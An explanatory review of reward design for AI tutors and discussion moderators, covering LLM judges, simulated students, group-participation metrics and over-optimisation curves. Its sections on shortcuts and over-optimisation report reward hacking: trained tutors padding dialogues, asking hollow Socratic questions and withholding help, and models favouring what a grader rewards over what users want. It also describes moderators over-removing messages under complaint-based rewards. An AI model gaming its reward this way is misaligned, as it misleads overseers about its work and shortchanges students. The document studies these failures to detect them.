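Under the leakage rule, a tutor loses marks for supplying a decisive step before the student has had a fair chance to reason, but it may explain directly once the student has tried several times and is still stuck.

The rubric also has a completion gate. If the judge decides that the tutoring was incomplete, the dialogue scores zero on every dimension, so a tutor can't earn marks for good questions without completing the tutoring. But a completed dialogue passes the gate even if it contains a false explanation. It loses marks for accuracy but can still earn them for warmth and good questions.

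When eight scores are combined, a dimension whose scores vary widely can outweigh the others. To prevent this, the method standardizes each dimension's scores across eight dialogues that the tutor holds with the same simulated student about the same problem. For each dialogue and dimension, it averages the judge's marks, rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and makes a small deduction for length. It then calculates how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the group's average for that dimension. The mean of a dialogue's eight standardized scores, one for each dimension, determines whether training makes that dialogue more likely.

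An invented example with two dimensions and four dialogues, ignoring length, shows what this changes:

| Dialogue | Leakage control | Emotional support | Plain average | Average in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, cooler tone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Leaks, warmer tone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't leak, cooler tone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Doesn't leak, warmer tone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

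Leakage counts four times as much as tone in a plain average, but the second method counts them equally, so a warm dialogue that gives the answer away ties with a cooler one that doesn't. A slightly warmer tone could in principle make up for a leaked answer, yet leakage control improved from 74.1 to 84.7 out of 100 when this step was added.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Helpful, Personalized, and Creative AI Tutors*, used a simpler reward. Their reward model reads a single question and answer and gives 0 to 2 points each for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. "Helpfulness" has an unusual meaning here, namely whether the answer is positive, ethical and socially responsible. The reward is a weighted sum:

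reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × personalisation + w₃ × creativity

The weights add up to one. If they are equal, an answer that scores 0, 1 and 2 gets the same reward as one that scores 1 on every dimension, so creativity can make up for a lack of helpfulness. None of the three dimensions, as Song and colleagues define them, measures whether the answer is correct, and the reward doesn't depend on what a student does next.

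### Do automated judges agree with teachers?

*PEARL* tested seven judges on 300 pairs of dialogues. Two experienced teachers compared each pair independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Picking at random would match the teachers' choice about half the time. *PEARL* also sorted the pairs by the difference between the scores that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had given the two dialogues.

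| Judge | All pairs | Closely matched pairs | Clearly different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge trained for *PEARL* | 82.0% | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% | 68.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 64.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 56.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.3% |
| MathTutorBench's reward model | 50.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% |
| Song and colleagues' reward model | 46.0% | 40.0% | 50.4% |

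Training compares dialogues between the same tutor and student about the same problem, so the closely matched pairs are the most relevant to it. On those pairs, even the best judge disagreed with the teachers about three times in ten. The percentages imply that there were only 75 such pairs, too few to tell the top three judges apart. The percentages also don't show whether the errors are random or come from a consistent bias that a tutor could learn to exploit.

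MathTutorBench is a set of tests of tutoring skills that comes with its own reward model. That model and the one from Song and colleagues did no better than chance here, which may be partly because the task didn't match the ones they were built for. Reward models for tutoring use different rubrics, and Song and colleagues' model learned from single answers, not whole dialogues. A developer who borrows a judge from another project would need to retest it on the new task.

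Song and colleagues trained one version of their model on labels from human experts and another on labels from a language model. The first matched the reference labels for helpfulness 62% of the time and the second 79%, with smaller gaps for the other two dimensions. They attribute the gaps to inconsistent human labelling and conclude that the machine-labelled version gives reliable rewards. But a language model's labels may be easier for another language model to predict without being better judgements of teaching. After training a tutor with this reward, Song and colleagues used only language models to score it.

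Automated judges also disagreed with human labels in other comparisons. The BEA 2025 shared task was a competition to assess AI tutors' replies automatically, and Adak and colleagues conclude from it that such assessment is still imperfect. They also cite tests in which LLM judges matched human labels on some aspects of teaching but not on others.

A judge that agrees with teachers on a fixed set of dialogues may agree with them less about a tutor trained on the judge's scores. The judge trained for *PEARL* gave the trained tutor 92.9 out of 100, slightly more than the 91.8 it gave GPT-5.1. In blind comparisons, however, teachers preferred GPT-5.1 52% of the time and the trained tutor 38%. The training still helped, since teachers preferred the trained tutor to the model it started from by 64% to 31%.

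The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an independent check, and it put GPT-5.1 slightly ahead, as the teachers did. But the check was not fully independent, because the closely related Gemini 3 Pro had labeled the judge's 803,000 training examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the judge may therefore share some preferences.

### Which shortcuts have trained tutors found?

Dialogue length is the clearest case of gaming. In *PEARL*, dialogues averaged 6.8 rounds before reinforcement learning and 16.7 after it, in a test that cut them off at 20. The judge's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6. More than half of that gain came from the score for getting students to reflect on their reasoning, which rose from 57.9 to 90.8. Each extra round gives the tutor another chance to ask for an explanation or a check. Some of those rounds might help a real student, but *PEARL* describes the dialogues as unnecessarily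 long and adds a deduction for length.

The deduction looks too small to matter. For a dialogue in the top scoring band, ten rounds more than the shortest completed dialogue in the group lower a score of 0.9 only to

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

But when every dialogue in the group falls in the same band, length is the only difference left, and measuring in standard deviations magnifies it. This probably explains why the average dialogue fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 when the researchers introduced the deduction. The overall score rose slightly, to 92.9, while the score for Socratic guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6. Either the shorter dialogues guided students less well or the judge had been rewarding the number of questions.

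Trained tutors have also asked questions that only sound Socratic, such as TutorRL's "2+3=?" when the answer was 5. *PEARL* reports results that are weaker evidence of the same problem. Its tutor improved on the starting model in Socratic guidance by 9.5 points when scored by its own judge, but by 4.2 when scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tutor may have learned a style of question that its judge overrates. However, Gemini's scores showed a larger improvement in leakage control than the judge's did, so the two models may just use the scale differently.

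When TutorRL's reward came only from its judges, the tutor rarely leaked answers but also gave little help, which is a mild form of endless withholding. A completion gate reduces the reward for this behavior.

There is less evidence that training on judges' scores makes tutors praise students more. In the Dutch trial, the router increasingly chose instructions that open every reply with praise or an acknowledgement, but those instructions differed from the others in many ways, so praise may not explain the shift. In *PEARL*, the starting model already scored 92.6 for emotional support, so more praise could do little to raise that score.

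A model could also learn the more general shortcut of working out what its grader rewards and providing that. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one training run without safety training, that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader would reward. The study did not concern tutoring, and a small tutor trained briefly on maths dialogues may not behave this way. If one did, rewriting the rubric to block one shortcut might only lead it to find another.

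### What simulated students get wrong

Teachers can check a judge by reading the dialogues it scored. A simulated student is harder to check, because they would need to know how a real student would have reacted to the same teaching. Adak and colleagues list five faults that make a tutor look better than it is.

A simulated student may only act confused. A language model that can easily solve 3(x − 4) = 18 may write "I'm lost" because its instructions describe a struggling student, then recover after almost any hint. The tutor then gets credit for clearing up a difficulty that never existed. The simulated student may also have knowledge it shouldn't, for example because the model has seen the answer, and this raises the solve rate whatever the tutor does.

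If a label in the simulated student's profile, such as "easily discouraged", determines every reply, a tutor that reads the label will seem to personalise its teaching better than it could with a real child. Simulated students may also learn faster, persist longer or ask for help at different moments than real students. If related models play the student and judge the dialogue, the tutor adapts to preferences that the two share.

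The last fault is a risk in *PEARL*, because the tutor and the simulated student both started from the same Qwen model and the judge is another Qwen model. The researchers also tested the finished tutor with simulated students from two other projects. It outscored the starting model by 11.0 and 14.9 points with those students, compared with 13.3 with the original one, so it hadn't merely learned the habits of one simulator. But the same judge scored all three tests.

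The simulated students may also be acting confused, judging by figures the project published. In 500 dialogues, the project's simulated student expressed uncertainty or confusion in 47.6% of turns, but made a wrong attempt in only 4.5% and showed a misconception in 1.7%. The simulated student from MathDial had similar rates of 51.8%, 3.2% and 1.9%. However, real students can be unsure and still right, and another 25.3% of turns by the project's simulated student contained a partly correct attempt. Without the same counts for real students, we can't tell whether the confusion is acted.

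### Comparisons with real students

The simplest test of a simulated student is whether people can tell it from a real one. *PEARL* took 1,000 moments from real tutoring dialogues and had experts guess which of two replies came from the actual student. The experts were right 61.8% of the time with its own simulator, and 63.3% and 65.3% with the two others. Guessing at random would give 50%, so all three simulators are fairly convincing, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

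Training depends on how the simulated student changes after being taught, so convincing replies aren't enough. Adak and colleagues call surface plausibility the weakest form of validation. They report that teachers found simulated students unrealistic in their attentiveness, language, emotion and consistency. They also cite *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated students with real ones and found differences in what they said, the errors they made and how they learned.

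Programming courses allow a more exact comparison, because students leave a record of every attempt. Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *PARASTUDENT*, trained small Qwen models on 6,911 submissions from the Berkeley course that also supplied the ratings of AI feedback. The models learned to predict a student's next attempt from that student's earlier ones, with or without the tutor's feedback. The researchers then compared the work of students from another semester with predictions from these models and from models that had only been told to act like a student.

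The difference is clearest in the share of automatic tests that a submission passes. On problems that also appeared in the training data, GPT-5's pass rate differed from the real student's by an average of 60 percentage points, presumably because it kept writing code that worked. The trained models were off by an average of 28 points. That is still a large error for an individual student, but their overall spread of pass rates was close to the real one.

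Niousha and colleagues also tested whether the simulators could identify the attempt sequences in which real students successfully applied the tutor's feedback more often than the median. Given one sequence above the median and one at or below it, the best trained model would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time. The prompted models would do so 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. A tutor trained with one of these prompted models as its student would get a reward that carried almost no information about which feedback real students could use.

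Even the trained models may not have learned much about the effect of teaching. Including the tutor's feedback in their input reduced their error in pass rates by less than one percentage point. The feedback may have made little difference to real students' results, or the models may have relied on the earlier code and made little use of the feedback.

### A student that never forgets

A simulator can also mislead through what its designer leaves out. Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, built a very simple simulated learner to see how an omission would shape a tutor. The tutor isn't a language model. It chooses at each step whether to teach, quiz or review, and each concept moves up through mastery levels from 0 to 3. The learner never forgets. The reward is

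- −1 for every step
- +1 for a correct quiz answer, or −0.2 for an incorrect one
- +500 when the learner has mastered everything

After training, the tutor did clearly better than a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing on the measure used in the reward. It brought the learner to full mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, depending on how much detail it had about the learner's progress, while the fixed cycle took about 37.

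Hallmark describes the resulting policy as quiz-dominant, but the shift was small. Quizzes made up 36.1% to 38.6% of the tutor's actions, compared with 33.3% for an even split, and reviews fell to about 30%. Hallmark attributes the shift to the immediate reward from quizzes and the lack of any special reward for reviewing when the learner can't forget.

The quiz bonus alone could produce this tilt toward quizzing. Teaching and reviewing always lose the tutor a point, but a correct quiz answer offsets the penalty for its step. Hallmark didn't train a version with forgetting or one without the quiz bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. More quizzing isn't necessarily bad teaching, since recalling material helps people remember it. Still, any simulated student that never forgets gives the tutor no reason to schedule reviews.

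### A simulator trained on students' records

If prompted models make poor students, the simulator can instead be trained on what real students did. *StudentSim* did this for chess, English as a second language, and maths. The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on pooled records from many students in a subject, to teach it common mistakes and how to respond to correction. They then trained a separate copy further for each of 60 students. A single student supplies little data, from 73 records for a language learner to 1,000 for a chess player.

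Each simulator received two scores from 0 to 1. Fidelity measures how closely it reproduces the student's own moves, answers or pattern of writing errors. Responsiveness measures how often it reaches the correct answer after a tutor's message about a mistake. The simulators were compared with GPT-5.4, which was prompted to play the same student from a description of that student's past work.

| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: trained simulator | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: trained simulator |
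|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The trained simulators were ahead throughout, but their lead in fidelity was large only in chess. There, their description of each player included likely next moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves, but the researchers left these moves out of GPT-5.4's description. Maia2 alone scored 0.45 for fidelity.

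A simulator can score high on responsiveness without being realistic, because the measure compares its revised answer with the correct one, not with what the real student did next. A perfect score would describe a student who understands every explanation immediately, which is close to the fault of learning too easily. The researchers reply that a tutor's reward has to show whether its guidance moved the student in the intended direction, and that collecting real students' reactions to every kind of guidance would cost too much.

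Tutors also got a higher reward for telling the simulated student the answer. In one chess test, the student found the best move 96% of the time after a full correction, which names the move, and 61% of the time after Socratic questions.

To train the chess tutor, the researchers multiplied three quantities:

reward = improvement in the move × style gate × accuracy gate

The improvement is tanh(gain/500), where the chess program Stockfish measures the gain in hundredths of a pawn. The style gate is e^(−2(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the explanation is Socratic. The accuracy gate lowers the reward when the explanation seems to misdescribe the board. A gain of five pawns gives a reward of 0.76 before the gates are applied. The style gate reduces this to 0.62 if p is 0.9, and to 0.15 if p is 0.2. If failed attempts get no reward and the accuracy gate doesn't lower any rewards,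 the success rates above give an average reward of 0.38 for Socratic guidance and 0.15 for telling. Without the style gate, the averages would be 0.46 and 0.73.

Because the gates multiply the reward, they also shrink the negative reward given when the simulated student's new move is worse than the old one. An explanation with mistakes about the board is then penalized less than an accurate one. This may rarely matter, since each exercise starts from a bad move that is easy to improve on, and the researchers don't report any tutor exploiting it.

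Eight competitive chess players then rated explanations from three tutors without knowing which was which, giving 74 sets of ratings:

| Tutor | Explanations without a seriously misleading error | Guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with the simulator and both gates | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

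This is better evidence than a score from another language model, because the raters played no part in the training. But it doesn't show that a more faithful simulated student caused the improvement, because the two large gains were in accuracy and personalisation, and only the third tutor had gates that rewarded these directly. The raters also judged personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, the style the gate favoured. On guidance, which no gate targeted so directly, the third tutor led the second by only 0.23 points.

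The researchers argue that the gates are part of the simulator's advantage, because they read its internal activity, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But the style gate was trained using an ordinary text classifier, and the accuracy gate was trained partly using a program that checks claims against the rules of chess. A developer could probably add similar checks to a reward that uses GPT-5.4. Training a tutor with the simulator and no gates would have shown whether the simulator has an advantage without them.

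The tutor also learned from the pooled chess simulator, so its results don't test the simulators that imitate individual players. *StudentSim* presents the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the simulators model only one response to one piece of guidance, not remembering or forgetting over time. Chess suited the experiment because Stockfish can score any move, whereas essays and open-ended maths would need another reliable way to score answers. The raters were strong players assessing explanations of other people's mistakes. The paper leaves it to a later study to test whether learners improve with the tutor.

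## What changes when the model moderates a discussion among students?

In a one-to-one lesson, a tutor replies whenever the student writes. A model that moderates a group also has to decide whether to speak, and its reward has to account for several students who may need different things.

Moderating can mean facilitating a discussion, for example by inviting a quiet student in, asking for reasons or summarising. It can also mean policing the discussion by flagging or removing messages that break the rules. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to measure how well a discussion is going, many of which could serve as rewards. The table adds reports and appeals, which platforms can also collect, and the entries in its last column are inferences.

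| Signal | Job | How to measure it | Cheapest way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | Facilitating | Count messages | Ask questions that need only one word |
| Balance of turns | Facilitating | Compare students' message counts | Prompt quiet students for empty replies, or discourage talkative ones |
| Replies to peers | Facilitating | Count how often students answer each other | Tell everyone to comment on the last message |
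| Civility | Both | Score messages for politeness or abuse | Steer students away from disagreement |
| Satisfaction | Both | Survey the students | Make everyone feel heard |
| Reports | Policing | Count complaints about messages | Remove anything that might offend |
| Appeals | Policing | Count challenges to removals | Remove very little, or make appeals hard |

Rewarding the model for keeping a discussion civil is risky in a classroom. Korre and colleagues point out that constructive disagreement can deepen understanding, and a class may stay polite even when nobody challenges a wrong explanation.

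### One score for several students

In this invented example, four students discuss whether their town should ban cars from its centre. Each row shows the same group with a different moderator, and lists the counts for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev in that order.

| What the moderator does | Messages | Total | Gini coefficient | Total × (1 − Gini) | Messages that give a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
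| Waits, then invites Dev in | 6, 6, 5, 3 | 20 | 0.13 | 17.5 | 4, 4, 3, 2 |
| Feeds the argument between Ana and Ben | 13, 11, 4, 0 | 28 | 0.41 | 16.5 | 7, 6, 2, 0 |
| Keeps asking everyone "Do you agree?" | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 0 | 24.0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, here in how many messages each student writes. It is 0 when everyone writes the same number and rises as a few students write a larger share of the messages. It equals the sum of the differences in message count between every pair of students, divided by the number of students times the total number of messages. In the first row, the differences add up to 10, so the coefficient is 10 / (4 × 20) = 0.125.

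A reward for total messages would favour the second moderator, even though Dev has stopped writing in that discussion. Multiplying that reward by the balance term puts the first moderator ahead of the second. But it also gives the third moderator the highest score, although most messages in its discussion are "yes" or "same here" and Dev never gives a reason.

Counting only messages that give a reason brings back the original problem, because the second moderator then wins 15 to 13. Applying the balance term to those messages gives scores of about 11.3, 8.8 and 3.5, which most teachers would probably find sensible. But the formula lowers the score when Dev is silent, even if Dev is listening closely.

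Talkative students also supply most of the data. In the second row, Ana and Ben wrote 24 of the 28 messages, so a reward model trained on that discussion would learn mainly what suits them.

### Human moderators in English discussion groups

*Moderation Matters* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 online discussions among people who speak English as a second language. Four came from a conversation club, and the other 13 involved volunteers whose first language was Chinese, most of them postgraduate students or recent graduates. Human moderators led ten of the 17.

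In the main comparison, one group of volunteers discussed six topics with a moderator, and another group discussed them without one. A language model scored each speaker's part in the conversation from 1 to 5. The average was 4.14 with a moderator and 3.41 without. The largest differences were in the scores for opening the conversation (4.25 with a moderator, 2.19 without) and closing it (4.62 with, 2.07 without), which isn't surprising, since the moderator was there to start and end the session. The study had only two moderators and did not test whether anyone's English improved.

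The moderated volunteer sessions averaged 591 sentences, compared with 421 in sessions without a moderator. But moderators supplied 298 of the 591, leaving about 293 from everyone else, so a count of students' contributions alone would have ranked the unmoderated sessions higher. The sessions may have differed in duration, so this doesn't prove that moderators caused others to say less.

Gao and colleagues also compared segments of discussion in which moderators did or did not use each of ten strategies. To give each segment one score, they weighted each speaker's score by how much that speaker said:

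segment score = sum of (speaker's share of the words × speaker's score)

Suppose a judge gives Ana and Ben 4.5, Chloe 3.5 and Dev 1 in the second discussion above, and all the messages are equally long. This formula gives 4.4, while a plain average gives 3.4. Dev's low score has no effect on the formula's result, because Dev said nothing. The formula may be reasonable for describing a conversation, but as a reward it would give a moderator no reason to help the student who most needs it.

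Segments scored 0.51 higher when the moderator echoed a speaker, by agreeing and then adding to the point (p = 0.04), and 0.68 lower when the moderator shared an opinion (p = 0.03). The study tested ten strategies, so there is a good chance that at least one such result is a fluke. Moderators may also echo when a discussion is already going well and offer opinions when it has stalled. According to the paper's abstract, acknowledgement and encouragement is the most effective strategy, but simple acknowledgement made almost no difference (0.09, p = 0.77). A model trained on these scores might learn to agree with whoever is speaking.

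### What groups prefer and what changes

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested live AI facilitators with 879 adults recruited online, not with students. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities. Their decisions helped determine where a real $7,200 went, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the donation.

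In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups held one discussion without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised, and one with a model that looked for problems such as agreeing too soon. Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001), and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support that:

| | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
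|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

The differences in inequality are well within the margin of error. Facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement either, though groups already agreed so much that there was little room for improvement.

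The facilitators did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, but a classroom facilitator could influence a discussion in the same way without stating an opinion.

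In the smaller experiment, which compared three models, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least. It wrote 226 words per discussion, compared with 539 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 579 for GPT-5 mini. Three models are too few to show that people prefer talkative facilitators, but a developer who chose among these by participant satisfaction would have rejected Haiku, whose groups wrote the most messages.

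Turn counts can also miss a benefit. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three adults a hiring task in which each person held some information that the others lacked. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups with one, although the model didn't know the answer. The number of messages and how unevenly members contributed words were similar with and without a facilitator, so a reward based on either would have missed the improvement. Some of the facilitated groups shared one facilitator, and in others each member had a private one. The share of correct decisions was the same, but people rated the shared facilitator more highly.

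An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five adults different kinds of help in choosing a host city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got the least active members to participate more and increased the amount of information shared, but decisions did not significantly improve. An AI rewarded for raising participation would still have scored well. The task may have been harder, because everyone's initial information favoured the same wrong city, whereas members of Córdova and colleagues' groups started out favouring different candidates.

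### Knowing when to speak

*To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) asked ten social science experts and six open language models whether a facilitator should step into a discussion. The analysis covered 721 excerpts, each six comments long, from online forums, debates and other discussions. Most of the experts usually chose not to intervene. The models chose to intervene much more often, and often did so to encourage people in discussions that the experts considered neutral. The study didn't include student groups or test whether intervening would have helped, so the experts' caution doesn't prove that the models were wrong.

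In a second task, the models predicted whether the real facilitator spoke next. One model predicted an intervention almost every time and caught 99% of the real ones, while another caught only 11%. A small classifier trained for the task caught about 56%, and about 40% of the interventions it predicted were real. How often a model favors intervening therefore depends on both the model and the question it is given.

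*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to speak in group chats written by other language models. The starting model, which had learned by imitation, missed 52.1% of the moments when it should have spoken and interrupted at 4.4% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. After reinforcement learning, it missed 18.6% and interrupted at 22.7%.

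This trade is worse than it looks because the model rarely needed to speak. Speaking was right in roughly 137 of every 1,000 examples. At that rate, the training would catch about 46 more useful moments per 1,000 examples but add about 158 more interruptions. The researchers had trained the model on equal numbers of moments for speaking and for silence, which may have made it speak too often. But with the natural proportions, it quickly learned never to speak, since silence was usually right.

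A reward can also undervalue speaking by judging each moment separately. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise a rulebook for facilitators, using an LLM judge and records of real discussions. The judge preferred the resulting decisions to those of expert-written prompts 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. In live discussions among adults recruited online, the new facilitator spoke about 25% less and people reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60), but they gave the facilitator lower ratings. The comparison is uncertain because the groups took part in separate studies, and those with the new facilitator began with lower expectations of AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge rewarded restraint at each turn without considering the effect of staying quiet for a whole discussion.

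### Has anyone trained a moderator on student discussions?

No one appears to have published a case of a moderator trained by reinforcement learning on real student discussions. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, used an AI facilitator with 45 undergraduates and report that the system supported engagement and positively influenced students' sensitivity to ethical issues. That facilitator followed written instructions and had no reward to game, and other AI characters also took part in the discussions.

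The closest example of a trained moderator comes from health counselling. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing* (Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to choose the facilitator's next move, such as a question or a reflection of what somebody had said. A language model then wrote the words. The other two participants in each conversation were simulated.

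With all four language models tested, training made the facilitator use more reflections, which counts as good practice in this kind of counselling. With three of them, it also made the facilitator ask more questions, although good practice calls for fewer. The simulated participants talked significantly more about changing their behaviour with only two of the models. A reward based on the facilitator's technique would therefore have shown more improvement than one based on the participants' response.

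A classroom moderator might learn to prompt students for comments with no substance or to favour talkative students, but this is an inference from the reward signals and from these other settings.

### Policing by complaints

Rewarding a model that moderates a discussion for receiving few complaints could lead it to remove far too much of what students write. This is also an inference, since none of these experiments trained a model on students' complaints.

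Suppose students report half of the abusive messages that stay up but appeal against only 5% of wrongful removals, and the model loses one point for each report or appeal. If a message has a probability p of being abusive, the model loses an average of 0.5 × p points by leaving it up and 0.05 × (1 − p) by removing it. Removal loses fewer points whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the model would delete a message it considered 90% likely to be harmless. If students appealed against half of wrongful removals, the threshold would rise to 50%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether the school tells students about removals and makes it easy to object.

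Students may also report a message because they dislike the opinion or the classmate who wrote it, and a model trained on reports would learn to remove those messages too. A discussion with no messages produces no complaints, so the model's score would also improve if frequent removals discouraged students from writing. Counting complaints per message would reduce this incentive, but the model could still improve its score by discouraging only the arguments most likely to draw complaints.

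Training on verified labels avoids some of these problems, because a wrongful removal counts as an error even if nobody appeals. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded for matching the correct label. The model is also scored on its reasoning, partly to prevent reward hacking. In a school, someone would still have to decide which heated messages were abuse and which were part of a worthwhile argument.

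## How can one tell that a tutor's reward has been gamed?

Researchers found the leaked answers, overlong dialogues and spoiled diagnoses described in earlier sections by measuring something besides the reward. A developer can do this systematically by saving a copy of the tutor at regular intervals during training and scoring each copy twice, once with the reward and once with an independent measure that was never used in training. As long as both scores rise, the tutor is probably improving. If the reward keeps rising while the other score levels off or falls, further training is probably teaching the tutor to earn more reward without tutoring better.

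### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this comparison its standard form. Asking people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to fit smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

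gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the drift from the starting model. A higher α means more improvement for a given drift, and a higher β means that over-optimisation sets in sooner. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a drift of about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly did better than chance, so a few hundred judgements from teachers may be too few for a tutoring project. A drift penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. The gold standard was itself a model, so the curve doesn't show what people would have preferred.

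Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices as the gold standard and found that the same formula fits these methods.

True quality can rise and then fall during training, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on which behaviour the proxy's errors favour. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. A developer who first checked accuracy halfway through the run would have missed the decline.

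### The same pattern with rubrics

Recent experiments with rubrics are closer to tutoring, because the reward comes from an LLM judge with written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked its answers to a different set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from about 67% to 46% by step 600.

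A judge that is always too generous can't explain this, because a constant bias would shift its whole curve without making one curve fall as the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still have changed as the model's style changed. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so the model couldn't rely on any one of them. This reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

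In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by a training judge that three outside judges all rejected. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) found that outside judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A tutor developer should therefore have some teachers compare dialogues without seeing the rubric.

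Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write an answer, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. Over each run, this likelihood closely tracked the outside judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with a weak training judge, both stopped improving at about the same time. The measure takes little compute, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

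### The nearest result for a tutor

Nobody appears to have published an over-optimisation curve for a tutor trained by reinforcement learning. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) is the closest study, but it compares only "before" and "after" and didn't use reinforcement learning.

In one study, an AI tutor planned five learning activities for a described student and made five choices for each activity, such as how much support to give. A metric scored how well each choice suited the student and averaged the results on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers took 30 cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored badly and trained an open Qwen model to imitate the highest-scoring plans. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But the plans' average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know what had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.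 Ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

In every plan, the trained model made the same choices for all five activities. The metric scores each activity as if the student were still a beginner, so it never rewards a plan for moving on. Suppose a worked example scores 0.8 for a beginner and an independent problem scores 0.2. Five worked examples average 0.8, while four followed by an independent problem average 0.68. The researchers recommend working out what a plan with a perfect score would look like and publishing it, which a developer could do before any training.

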